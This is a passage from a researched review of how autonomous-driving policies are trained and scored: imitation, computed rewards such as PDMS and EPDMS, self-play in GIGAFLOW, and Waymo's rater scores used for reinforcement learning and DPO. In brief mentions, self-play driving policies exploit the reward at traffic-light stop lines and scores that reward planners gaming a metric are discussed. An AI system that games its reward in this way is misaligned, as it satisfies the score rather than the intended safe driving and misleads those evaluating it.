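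The policies were much worse at picking out the vehicle that mattered. Jeon and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the expected positions of other vehicles from a policy's internal numbers. Before a collision, the signal for the area close to the car became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid it. The policies' closed-loop driving also largely stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours.

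Recordings of human drivers do much less to correct covariate shift. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), further open-loop training of AutoVLA, a driving model built on a language model, raised its rate of hitting pedestrians in closed-loop tests from 36% to 75%. Training it in closed loop, where its own actions determined what came next, reduced the rate to 12%.

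Policies can also keep relying on misleading signals when they are trained on more data. Jeon and colleagues removed every other vehicle from their test scenes, which should have made driving easier. Instead, the policies left the road more often, apparently because they had come to rely on traffic being present. Policies trained on more data were less affected. In Holtz and colleagues' tests, however, the planner with the most data still ran red lights in 19% of its failed runs. In one, it drove through the light once the pedestrians had finished crossing, which Holtz and colleagues take as a sign of causal confusion.

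Giving the planner less detail helped about as much as giving it more data. When Holtz and colleagues reduced the single-answer planner's view of its surroundings from 10,000 cells to 375, its success rate rose from 36% to 57%. They suspect that the detailed view had let it memorize landmarks instead of responding to traffic. The open-loop error fell only from 1.45 to 1.43 meters, so a scaling curve based on that error would not have shown the improvement.

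The habits of the drivers themselves are part of what the policy learns. Let $h(y \mid o)$ be how often drivers choose action $y$ in situation $o$. The average log-probability loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim h}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid o)\big] = H(h) + \mathrm{KL}\big(h \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The entropy $H(h)$ measures how unpredictable the drivers are, and no policy can reduce it. The second part reaches zero when the policy chooses every action exactly as often as the drivers do. If 5% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign, the policy with the lowest loss assigns a 5% probability to rolling through it. Picking the most typical of many plans, as Waymo's software did, would usually remove such a rare habit but keep one that most drivers share, such as going slightly over the speed limit.

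Extra data can also come from the general public, because Waymo's cars record every vehicle around them. Baniodeh and colleagues found that training on these observed drivers also improved predictions for Waymo's own car. Ten observed miles helped as much as two or three miles driven by a safety driver. Observed miles are cheap to add, but Waymo does not choose or train the people who drive them.

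## Imitation followed by rewards that software computes

Behavior cloning minimizes the distance from what a human driver did, no matter how many recordings are added. To teach a policy that hitting a cyclist is worse than taking an unusual line through a bend, developers usually add a *computed reward*, a score that software calculates from collisions, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with no human judge. Software can score any trajectory the policy might choose, including ones that no human drove, but someone has to decide in advance which measurements stand for good driving.

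### Waymo adds two penalties to imitation

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined behavior cloning with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Most of the team worked at Waymo, whose ChauffeurNet developers had suggested reinforcement learning four years earlier but had not tried it. The policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(o_t,a_t)\Big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a \mid o)\big] .$$

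The first term is the total reward $R$ that the policy collects by driving in simulation, where $\gamma = 0.92$ makes later rewards count for less. The second is ordinary behavior cloning on the recordings $D$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in situations that the recordings cover well, but only the reward guides it in situations that no recorded driver got into.

The reward has two parts. Let $d_c$ be the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle and $d_e$ the distance past the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. Then

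$$R = \min(d_c - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_e,\ -2,\ 0),$$

where "clip" keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 meters from another vehicle gets −0.6, and a car 0.25 meters inside the road edge gets −0.75. A car that stays at least a meter from both gets zero, even if it never moves. As with ChauffeurNet's penalties, the policy has to learn from the human drivers how to get anywhere.

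Lu and colleagues also sorted the driving by difficulty. They cut it into ten-second scenes and trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's own planners would have a collision or near miss in each. The classifier learned from about 86,000 examples that people had labeled yes or no, so human judgment did enter the process, but only to choose scenes. The best policies of every type came from training on the hardest 10%. These are their failure rates, where a failure is a ten-second run with at least one collision or departure from the road:

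| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, adding the reward cut failures by 55% compared with plain cloning. The paper's headline figure of 38% is the reduction compared with closed-loop imitation, in which the policy drives in simulation and learns to behave like the human. Over all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often than the combined method, so the reward helped most in difficult scenes, where human examples are scarce.

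The choice of training scenes mattered almost as much as the reward. Cloning on all scenes gave a failure rate of 9.74% on the hardest 1% of scenes, and cloning only on difficult scenes reduced it to 5.79%.

The combined policy was also slower, covering 12% less distance than the human. In a smaller experiment, a modest reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large rise in failures, but a large reward made the driving worse.

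The other road users in the simulator replayed their recorded movements. The researchers examined 40 failures of the combined policy, and in 15 of them another vehicle hit the car because the car was no longer where the human had been. Real drivers might have braked, so the simulator probably produces too many of these failures. It also gives the policy no practice with drivers who react.

### The NAVSIM driving score

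Later researchers have mostly taken their reward from a public benchmark. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives a planner the sensor data from one moment of a recorded drive and asks for a four-second plan. Software then moves the car along that plan on a map while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The result is the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

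NC stands for "no at-fault collision". It is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object and 1 otherwise. DAC, for "drivable area compliance", is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise. EP is progress along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely achieve with exact knowledge of the scene. TTC, for "time to collision", is 0 if the car would soon hit something at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. C is 1 if acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) stay within comfortable limits.

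Suppose PDM-Closed could cover 40 meters in the four seconds:

| Plan | NC | DAC | EP | TTC | C | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers 32 m at a safe distance | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Covers 40 m but follows too closely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Stays parked | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Covers 40 m and hits a cyclist | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The safety terms multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that hits the cyclist cannot make up for it with more progress. Among plans without a collision, the weights determine the ranking, and with these weights a plan that tailgates scores the same as one that never sets off.

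Researchers usually multiply the score by 100 and report the average over about 12,000 test scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that multiplying the average of each component does not give this figure. For TransFuser, a planner trained by imitation on camera and laser data, that calculation gives about 80, while its actual PDMS is 84.0. The two differ because a bad plan often fails on several components at once.

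PDMS is harder to game than the nuScenes error. A planner given only the car's own motion and a navigation command scored 65.6, far below TransFuser. In a comparison of 151 planners, PDMS also matched closed-loop results better than a score based on distance from the human's path did. But the planner gets no feedback during the four seconds, so small errors have little time to build up. PDMS also does not account for traffic lights or stop signs.

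### DriveDPO: preferred and rejected paths chosen by rules

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected trajectory for the same scene. In *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), software chooses both. The network assigns a probability to each of 8,192 fixed trajectories, obtained by grouping similar human paths.

In the first stage of training, the target probability of each trajectory $a_i$ depends on its score and its closeness to the human's path:

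$$p(a_i) \propto \text{Sim}(a_i)^{0.1} \times \text{PDMS}(a_i)$$

Sim is larger for trajectories closer to the human's. A trajectory that scores zero gets essentially no probability, even if it closely follows the human's path. If two trajectories have the same score, the one closer to the human's path gets more probability.

The second stage builds the pairs:

1. Draw 1,024 trajectories from the current policy.
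2. Take the one with the highest target probability as the preferred trajectory.
3. Among those with a PDMS below 0.3, take the one closest to the human's path as the rejected trajectory.
4. Train on the pair with the DPO loss.

The rejected path therefore looks human but might, for example, clip a curb. An imitation loss hardly penalizes such a path because it is close to the recording. Rejecting the worst of the 1,024 paths instead produces pairs that are too easy to tell apart.

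| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the human only | 82.5 |
| Rules only | 87.2 |
| Both | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO with the best and worst trajectories | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO with unsafe trajectories close to the human's | 90.0 |

Most of the improvement came from including the rules in the target, which added 6.3 points. Training on pairs with DPO then added 1.2. With rules alone, the policy made more progress but caused more collisions than with both the rules and closeness to the human path, so the human path was still useful. Three training runs of TransFuser, identical except for their random starting points, had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. The 1.2-point gain is about twice that, but the 0.7-point difference between the two ways of choosing pairs could be chance.

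DriveDPO was also trained on the score used to test it, which gave it an advantage. Bench2Drive, also used to test TakeAD, is a closed-loop test of 220 simulated routes. DriveDPO completed 30.6% of them without infractions, compared with 30.0% for the best of four older planners and 40.8% for TakeAD. The comparison leaves out the version without DPO, so it doesn't show whether the pairs improved closed-loop driving.

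Using only two of 1,024 scored trajectories also wastes information. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy without pairs in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. Software keeps the quarter of the trajectories closest to the human's path and sorts them by computed reward into "desirable", "undesirable" and a middle group. The policy then learns from each trajectory separately.

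Other planners have since roughly matched the human PDMS score of 94.8. The planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) reached 94.6, and Yang and colleagues list one called EvaDrive at 94.9. But EvaDrive succeeded on only 40% of the Bench2Drive routes, so a human-level score on four-second plans is weak evidence that a planner can finish a trip.

### ZTRS: learning from rewards alone

DriveDPO still favors paths close to the human's. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ZTRS*, removed that preference and trained a camera-based planner on computed rewards alone. Their reward is based on the Extended PDM Score (EPDMS) from NAVSIM's second version:

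$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \text{DDC} \times \text{TLC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{LK} + 2\,\text{HC} + 2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The new multipliers are for driving in the correct direction (DDC) and obeying traffic lights (TLC). LK measures lane keeping, HC measures comfort given the car's recent motion, and EC measures whether successive plans fit together smoothly.

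For each recorded scene, software scores all 16,384 trajectories on a fixed list. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_{a} \Psi(o,a)\,\pi_\theta(a \mid o) ,$$

where $\Psi$ is the EPDMS of trajectory $a$, minus a penalty of 0.2 if it fits badly with the policy's previous plan. After subtracting the penalty, the researchers shift $\Psi$ so that its average is zero. Trajectories that score above average then become more likely and the others less likely. The policy doesn't have to find good trajectories by trial and error, because software has already scored the whole list.

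On ordinary scenes, ZTRS scored 85.3, while the same network trained to imitate the human scored 86.2. ZTRS stayed on the road slightly more often (99.4% against 98.7%) but made less progress (84.1 against 88.5).

ZTRS did better on Navhard, a set of difficult scenes with a second round of planning. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, built this second round from artificial camera views of places where the car might be after four seconds. Views close to where the first plan ended count most, so the test partly measures recovery from errors. ZTRS scored 45.5, the best result for a sensor-based planner in the comparison, but only 0.2 points above the runner-up. It needed a shorter list of trajectories at test time to reach that score, and scored 43.4 with the full list. The rule-based PDM-Closed, which receives exact positions, scored 51.3.

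So a planner can learn to drive about as well from rules as from demonstrations, at least when judged by those rules. But human driving still shaped the training. The fixed list came from grouping recorded human paths, and every training scene began where a human driver had put the car, so the policy never had to deal with the results of its own earlier errors.

### GIGAFLOW: learning to drive among copies of itself

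Self-play does give a policy that experience. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple in which one network controls up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at once. The network has only six million parameters and never trains on human driving. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users, but not where they are going.

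Each simulated driver gets a reward for reaching its destination, avoiding collisions and staying centered in its lane. It loses reward for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating too sharply. The simulator varies the weights of these terms from driver to driver and gives the network the weights of the driver it is controlling. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network has to drive among all of them without being given the other drivers' weights. After training, a developer can choose a careful style just by setting the weights.

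A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the paper's figure of less than $5 per million kilometers, the run costs under $8,000. In an hour, the simulator produces 4.4 billion steps of driving with rewards, while a person could compare roughly a thousand pairs of clips.

The policy then beat the best earlier results on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax) without training on any of them. On Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that the policy could have avoided only five of them. The benchmarks' definitions of good driving differ widely. For example, running a red light is penalized almost as heavily as a collision in CARLA but not at all in nuPlan.

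In long simulations, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometers, or 17.5 years, between incidents. US drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable, because every other road user in the simulations was the same policy with its weights set for safety, and the policy never had to cope with a camera missing a pedestrian. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out perception.

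A policy that has practiced only with copies of itself may also depend too much on other drivers' cooperation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on GIGAFLOW's ideas for use in Tartu, Estonia. Its policies scored lower than GIGAFLOW's. They disregarded stop signs, relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, and exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines in unintended ways. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behavior as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, and adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human behavior.

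A little human data can help when there are few maps to practice on. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps without human data caused a collision in 28.9% of tests with rule-following traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human demonstrations cut this to 16.8%, while adding three hours cut it only to 21.8%. Training on 1,000 maps helped much more, with a rate of 5.8% and no human data.

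### Reinforcement learning in vehicles on the road

Some companies now say they use reinforcement learning for real vehicles. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) presents self-play as how the company trains its autonomous trucks for rare, dangerous combinations of events, such as a car darting out of an on-ramp while another driver drifts over and a third brakes hard. Tesla has also mentioned reinforcement learning in its simulator but has given few details.

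Published road tests are scarce. Yang and colleagues mention three planners, HDP, DriveAnchor and RAD-2, whose developers refined them after imitation training and tested them on real roads or vehicles. The tests differ too much in vehicles, sensors, situations and measures to be compared. Computed rewards are well established in research, but little public evidence shows how much they improve the driving of cars in service.

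### Where the rules mark down human drivers

If a computed reward measured good driving accurately, skilled human drivers should score close to 1. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, found that the trained drivers in NAVSIM's recordings average 0.92 on EPDMS in the training scenes and 0.90 in the test scenes. These averages are inflated, because the benchmark's designers had removed every scene in which the human's PDMS was below 0.8.

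The drivers lost almost no points for collisions or leaving the road. In the test scenes, they averaged 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping. With the weights above, progress accounts for about four of the ten points they lost, and lane keeping for between one and two. They lost most of the rest on traffic lights and comfort.

A driver fails the lane-keeping check by being more than half a meter from the lane center for more than two seconds. People do this deliberately, for example to leave room for a stopped vehicle. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) notes that the check is off at intersections because the marked center lines may be unreliable there. Failing the check lowers the score by 2/16, or 0.125, as does a 40% loss of progress. Driving around a stopped van at normal speed therefore scores no better than staying in the lane and covering only 60% of the distance, if the two plans are otherwise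 perfect. Song and colleagues show a case in which a car that moves left to keep a safe gap scores lower than one that stays in its lane and makes needlessly little progress.

The progress measure has a similar fault, because it compares the human's progress with that of a planner, PDM-Closed, regardless of why the human slowed down. On the PDMS test, PDM-Closed scored 86.9 for time to collision, while the humans scored 100. Drivers therefore lose points for being slower than a planner that leaves smaller safety margins.

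As a partial remedy, Cao and colleagues added a filter to EPDMS that ignores a violation if the human driver committed the same one in that scene. This removes the penalty for swinging around the stopped van, and for apparent violations caused by labeling errors. The filter applies only when the human scores zero on a component, so a driver who makes 70% of the reference progress still loses points. If the filter removed every other deduction, human drivers would average about 0.96 in the test scenes. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare because some predate a correction to the filter, as *DriveFuture* (2026) explains.

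The filter also helps only if developers use it in training. ZTRS was trained without it, so its policy could lose reward for leaving the lane center even where the human driver had good reason to. Yang and colleagues add that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change is natural or a car gives way at the right moment.

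## Waymo's rater scores: a direct test of copying against comparing

Fixed rules can penalize a good driver for leaving room around a stopped van. An alternative is to ask people to judge the driving. Waymo did this on a small scale for WOD-E2E, its 2025 dataset of rare and difficult scenes, by having trained raters score several possible trajectories for some of the scenes. Researchers have since used the scores to test planners, to provide rewards in reinforcement learning and to build preferred and rejected pairs for DPO. One study trained the same policy by copying the top-rated trajectories and by comparing trajectories, an unusually direct test of the two approaches.

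### From a video to three scores

The dataset contains 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, which Xu and colleagues selected from Waymo's driving logs. They labeled a segment as follows:

1. A rater watches the whole video and works out what the critical event is and what the car should do about it. The rater then finds the earliest frame in which the event is visible and writes down the reason for choosing it.
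2. An existing prediction model generates up to 64 trajectories starting from that frame.
3. Software sorts these by speed, acceleration and lane changes, then keeps a varied set, usually fewer than 12.
4. The rater picks three. At least one must be good driving, and the other two should show different behavior, which may be worse.
5. The rater scores each of the three from 0 to 10.

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. The deductions add up, and the rater can take off more when a trajectory has several faults. The rater views each trajectory alongside the recorded movements of everyone else in the scene to see how it would turn out.

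Each trajectory is scored separately, but the scores can be turned into pairwise comparisons. If three trajectories score 10, 8 and 5, they give three pairs, because the first beats the other two and the second beats the third. Equal scores give no pair. For example, a trajectory that passes too close to a cyclist loses 2 points for safety and scores 8. One that brakes needlessly and then dawdles loses 1 point for each fault and also scores 8. Someone comparing the two directly might well prefer the slow one, but the scores don't record that preference. They do, however, show how good each trajectory is, which a pairwise comparison doesn't.

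One instruction is to choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. This may make the test easier than it looks. Xu and colleagues intended the instruction to avoid a bias from the car's motion history. But planners in this benchmark may use the car's last four seconds of motion, so their input can already contain part of the right answer. A similar clue helped planners without cameras do well on nuScenes.

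Waymo has released ratings only for the 479 validation segments, with one rated frame in each and 1,437 scored trajectories in all. It withholds the ratings for the 1,505 test segments and uses them to grade the plans that researchers submit. The 2,037 training segments have no ratings. According to the dataset's web page, *End-to-End Driving*, the recordings mix manual and autonomous driving without labels to tell them apart. A policy that copies the recordings therefore sometimes copies Waymo's own software.

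### The Rater Feedback Score

A planner's output will rarely coincide with one of the three rated trajectories, so Waymo needed a rule for scoring new plans. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) gives a plan the rating of a trajectory that it stays close to, and less if it strays. Let $s_i$ be the rating of trajectory $i$. At $t$ seconds into the plan, let $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ be the plan's distances from that trajectory along the direction of travel and to the side. Then

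$$\text{RFS} = \max\!\left(4,\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t\in\{3,5\}} \max_i\ s_i \times 0.1^{\,e_{i,t}}\right), \qquad e_{i,t} = \max\!\left(\max\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\ 0\right).$$

The limits $\tau$ define a rectangle, called the trust region, around the rated trajectory. If the rated trajectory starts at 11 meters per second or more, the sideways limit is 1.0 meter at three seconds and 1.8 meters at five. The limits along the road are four times as large, at 4.0 and 7.2 meters. All the limits shrink at lower starting speeds, to half these values below 1.4 meters per second.

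Suppose the car is traveling at 11 meters per second, and a plan stays 1.5 meters to the side of a trajectory rated 8 and far from the other two trajectories. At three seconds, the plan is outside the limit, with $e = 1.5/1.0 - 1 = 0.5$, so it scores $8 \times 0.1^{0.5} \approx 2.5$. At five seconds, 1.5 meters is within the limit, so the plan gets the full 8. The average is about 5.3. At walking pace, the same gap would be outside both limits, and the average would be about 0.9, which the floor raises to 4.

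*Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, Waymo's web page for the public competition, describes two details differently. It matches each plan to the closest rated trajectory instead of the one that gives the highest score, and it applies the floor of 4 to plans outside the trust regions. If the floor applied separately at each time, the example would score 6 instead of 5.3. The competition then averages the results over 11 types of scene, so a type with few scenes counts as much as a common one.

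RFS avoids a well-known fault of average displacement error (ADE), because a plan can differ from what the recorded driver did and still get full marks. It is still coarse. The limit along the road is wide because distances are hard to judge from camera images, but 7 meters can be the difference between stopping before a crosswalk and stopping on it. Only the positions at three and five seconds count, so a plan can brake jerkily in between without losing points. The score also can't fall below 4, which hides differences between bad plans. A plan that turns right where all three rated trajectories turn left scores 4, and so would an excellent plan that resembled none of the three.

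### Do the ratings agree with a simulator?

Xu and colleagues checked the scores in Waymax, a driving simulator. They made the simulated car follow the rated trajectories while other road users reacted to it, then measured collisions, departures from the road, progress and similar outcomes. The trajectory with the highest RFS was the best by these measures 82% of the time. The trajectory with the lowest ADE was the best 51% of the time, and choosing one of the three at random would succeed about a third of the time.

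This is good evidence that the raters' judgments are sensible. It is weaker evidence about the score that a new plan receives, because the car followed trajectories that people had rated directly, so the matching rule, with its limits and its floor, was hardly used. No policy drove the car, so the check also does not cover how errors build up. The simulator is an imperfect standard in these scenes too. Xu and colleagues argue that leaving the road can be the right way to avoid a crash, yet departures from the road were among the outcomes they measured. The raters could have been right in some of the 18% of cases where they and the simulator disagreed.

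Published results from competing planners show that RFS and ADE measure different things. Across 19 submissions, Xu and colleagues found only a mild tendency for planners with lower ADE to have higher RFS. WayNet was among the best planners on ADE but scored well below most others on RFS, while HMVLM had the opposite pattern.

### Poutine: the score as a reward

RFS can serve as a reward because software can calculate it for any plan. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used it to refine a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. The model first learned by imitation from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's difficult scenes, with captions that a larger model wrote. It then trained on the 479 rated scenes with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a policy's outputs with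 each other.

For each scene, the policy generates eight plans, and software calculates a reward $r_i$ for each, based on its RFS and whether its format is correct. The training signal for plan $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the eight rewards and $\sigma_r$ their standard deviation. Plans with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. Leaving aside the format and any rescaling, if seven plans score 4 and one scores 9, the good plan gets a signal of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight score 4, there is nothing to learn from the scene, even if one plan was nearly right and another was headed for a wall. Yang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of the method, since a group of plans with similar rewards teaches the policy little.

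Training with this reward raised Poutine's score on the hidden test scenes from 7.91 to 7.99, enough to top the competition's leaderboard. AutoVLA, another vision-language model, scored 7.56 after training with ADE as the reward. Xu and colleagues conclude from this contrast that a reward works best when it matches the final measure. That is plausible, but the choice of reward explains little of the gap between these two planners, because Poutine already scored 7.91 before reinforcement learning.

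With imitation alone, Poutine scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, almost the same as the recorded driving, which scored 8.13. The recorded path falls short of 10 partly because it need not be close to any of the three rated trajectories, which came from a model. Without the Japanese driving, the imitation score fell to 7.95, and without the captions it fell to 7.94. Each therefore seems to have raised the score about twice as much as the reward did, although the figures come from different sets of scenes.

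Training with an RFS reward is also similar to copying. No person judges the policy's own plans. A plan gets the highest reward when it ends up near the top-rated trajectory, so the policy learns much the same thing as it would by imitating that trajectory. Unlike imitation, the reward tolerates small deviations and gives partial credit for being near the second-best trajectory.

### Later planners trained on the scores

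Later planners have used the ratings in much the same way. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) reached 8.08 on the hidden test. Its planner first outputs a maneuver, such as accelerating straight ahead, and then a trajectory. After supervised training alone, the maneuver and trajectory could disagree. At one green light, the maneuver was to accelerate, but the trajectory hardly moved the car, much like the cars with the inertia problem in NoCrash.

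Using the rater scores from the 479 scenes as a reward raised the score of the smaller version of DriveMA from 7.89 to 8.01, but the share of trajectories that matched the maneuver the model had named fell from 91.3% to 88.5%. Adding rewards for this match and for choosing the same maneuver as the expert raised the share to 98.8% and the score to 8.06.

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, set a new record of 8.135 in October 2026. They added a small controller to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before it plans, and left the model unchanged. The controller learned how strongly the written reasoning should affect each step of the plan. They trained it on 120 rated scenes and tested it on 358 others, where it raised the score from 8.24 to 8.30.

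Seo and Joa also used the 120 scenes to fine-tune the part of Alpamayo that produces trajectories, with the rater score as the reward, but this lowered its score to 8.19. A few hundred ratings may be enough to adjust a good planner but too few to retrain one safely.

### VL-DPO: a model picks the best of twelve

None of these planners trained on pairs, but the one in *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Waymo researchers, did. That planner was MotionLM, a network that predicts movements one small step at a time, as a language model predicts words. It had learned by imitation from a large internal collection of driving. Its input was the road map, the traffic lights and the tracks of other road users, as extracted by Waymo's own systems, rather than camera images.

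Since human ratings are scarce, they had a general-purpose vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between trajectories. It had no special training for the task. The method works as follows:

1. The pretrained policy produces 12 possible trajectories for a scene.
2. Software draws each one on its own top-down picture of the road and combines the 12 pictures into one image.
3. Gemini receives this image, a wide view from the three front cameras at five moments one second apart, the car's speed and its route.
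4. A prompt takes Gemini through a series of questions about the scene, the important objects, how they relate to each other, what they will do next, the risks and the best maneuver.
5. Gemini then picks the best trajectory by its number.
6. The chosen trajectory $y^*$ forms a pair with each of the 11 others, and the policy trains on the average DPO loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{i=1}^{11} L_{\text{DPO}}(y^*,\, y_i)$$

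Gemini is needed only to prepare the training data, so it does not slow down the policy in the car.

The trajectories Gemini picked were slightly better than those the policy gave the highest probability, with an average RFS of 7.30 against 7.23. The difference in ADE, measured in this study from the trajectory that the raters scored highest, was larger, at 2.95 meters against 3.19. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues explain that once a plan is inside a trust region, moving it closer to the rated trajectory reduces ADE but doesn't change RFS.

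They then trained several versions of the policy. "Copying" means imitating the top-rated trajectory in each scene. The human pairs come from the order of the three ratings.

| Training after pretraining | RFS | RFS, average over all 12 plans | ADE over 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.29 | 7.08 | 3.11 m |
| Model-made pairs only | 7.44 | 7.37 | 3.79 m |
| Copying only | 7.84 | 7.86 | 3.08 m |
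| Copying and human pairs | 8.01 | 7.98 | 2.67 m |
| Copying and model-made pairs | 8.16 | 8.07 | 2.88 m |

Copying raised the pretrained policy's score by 0.55 points, while model-made pairs alone raised it by 0.15. On top of copying, human pairs added 0.17 points and model-made pairs added 0.32. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues conclude that the strength of DPO is "not in replacing imitation learning, but in augmenting it". They say that copying teaches the policy what to do, while the pairs teach it what to avoid.

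### Why copying did more by itself

One reason copying helps more than the model-made pairs is that both trajectories in those pairs come from the policy. If none of its 12 plans moves over for a fallen scooter, Gemini can only choose the least bad one, and training on that choice will not directly teach the policy to move over. A different model generated the top-rated trajectory, and a person looking for good driving picked it from that model's outputs, so it can show the policy something new.

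Training on pairs alone also moved the policy further from the top-rated trajectories, raising ADE from 3.11 to 3.79 meters. Training can lower the DPO loss by making the rejected trajectories very unlikely without making the chosen ones more likely. The probability removed from the rejected trajectories may go to ones that nobody has judged. Copying limits this because it directly raises the probability of a good trajectory.

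TakeAD's results fit this explanation. Training on pairs alone led to a higher success rate than imitation alone, and the preferred actions came from a rule-based program, so the pairs added better driving from outside the policy.

However, the VL-DPO study does not isolate the difference between copying and comparing. The copying version used human ratings, while the version trained only on pairs used Gemini's choices, so the two differed in both the method and the judge. A cleaner test would train one policy to copy the top-rated trajectories and another on pairs from the same ratings, without copying, but the study used human pairs only in combination with copying.

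The "copying" here also differs from plain behavior cloning, because a rater had already decided which of the three trajectories was best, much as Tesla's labelers decided which clips were worth imitating. The 0.55-point gain therefore combines the benefits of the ratings and of extra training on difficult scenes. Training another version to copy the recorded path in the same scenes would have separated the two. The evidence so far suggests that human judgment may be valuable mainly for choosing what to copy.

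A simpler use of Gemini came close to the best result. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues gave the copying policy Gemini's recommended maneuver, such as "right lane change", as an extra input. This raised the policy's rater score from 7.84 to 8.06, and its ADE of 2.72 meters was lower than that of the policy trained on model-made pairs. But Gemini then has to run while the car is driving.

### Are model-made pairs better than human ones?

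The policy trained on copying and Gemini's pairs scored 0.15 points higher on RFS than the one trained on copying and human pairs. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that Gemini's comparisons are more varied and informative, while human preferences can be noisy. RFS does not obviously favor Gemini's pairs, since it comes from human ratings like those behind the human pairs. The ranking reverses on ADE, where the policy trained with human pairs did better, at 2.67 meters against 2.88.

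The number of pairs also differed. Three ratings give at most three pairs per scene, while one choice from 12 trajectories gives 11. But those 11 pairs all come from one judgment and have the same winner, so they don't rank the other trajectories. The second-best plan counts as just as wrong as the worst, even if it is almost identical to the best.

This imbalance has little to do with whether the judge is a person. Waymo's raters already looked at several candidates, often close to a dozen. If they had marked the best of the whole set, each scene would have produced nearly as many pairs as Gemini's choice did, with very little extra work.

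The source of the trajectories may matter even more. Gemini compared plans that the policy had produced, so making the rejected ones less likely corrected driving that the policy might have chosen. The human ratings covered trajectories from another model, and some of these may already have been so unlikely under MotionLM that lowering their probability further would hardly change its driving. To find out whether Gemini is the better judge, researchers would have to ask people to choose from the same 12 plans. DriveCritic collected pairwise judgments from people, but for a different purpose.

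### How much 479 scenes can show

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues tested the policies on human ratings held out from training. They list 2,037 training and 479 validation scenes but do not state which scenes supplied the ratings used in training. The public dataset has ratings only for the validation scenes. If they used only those ratings, they must have split them between training and testing, which would have left both sets small. They may instead have used ratings that Waymo has not released.

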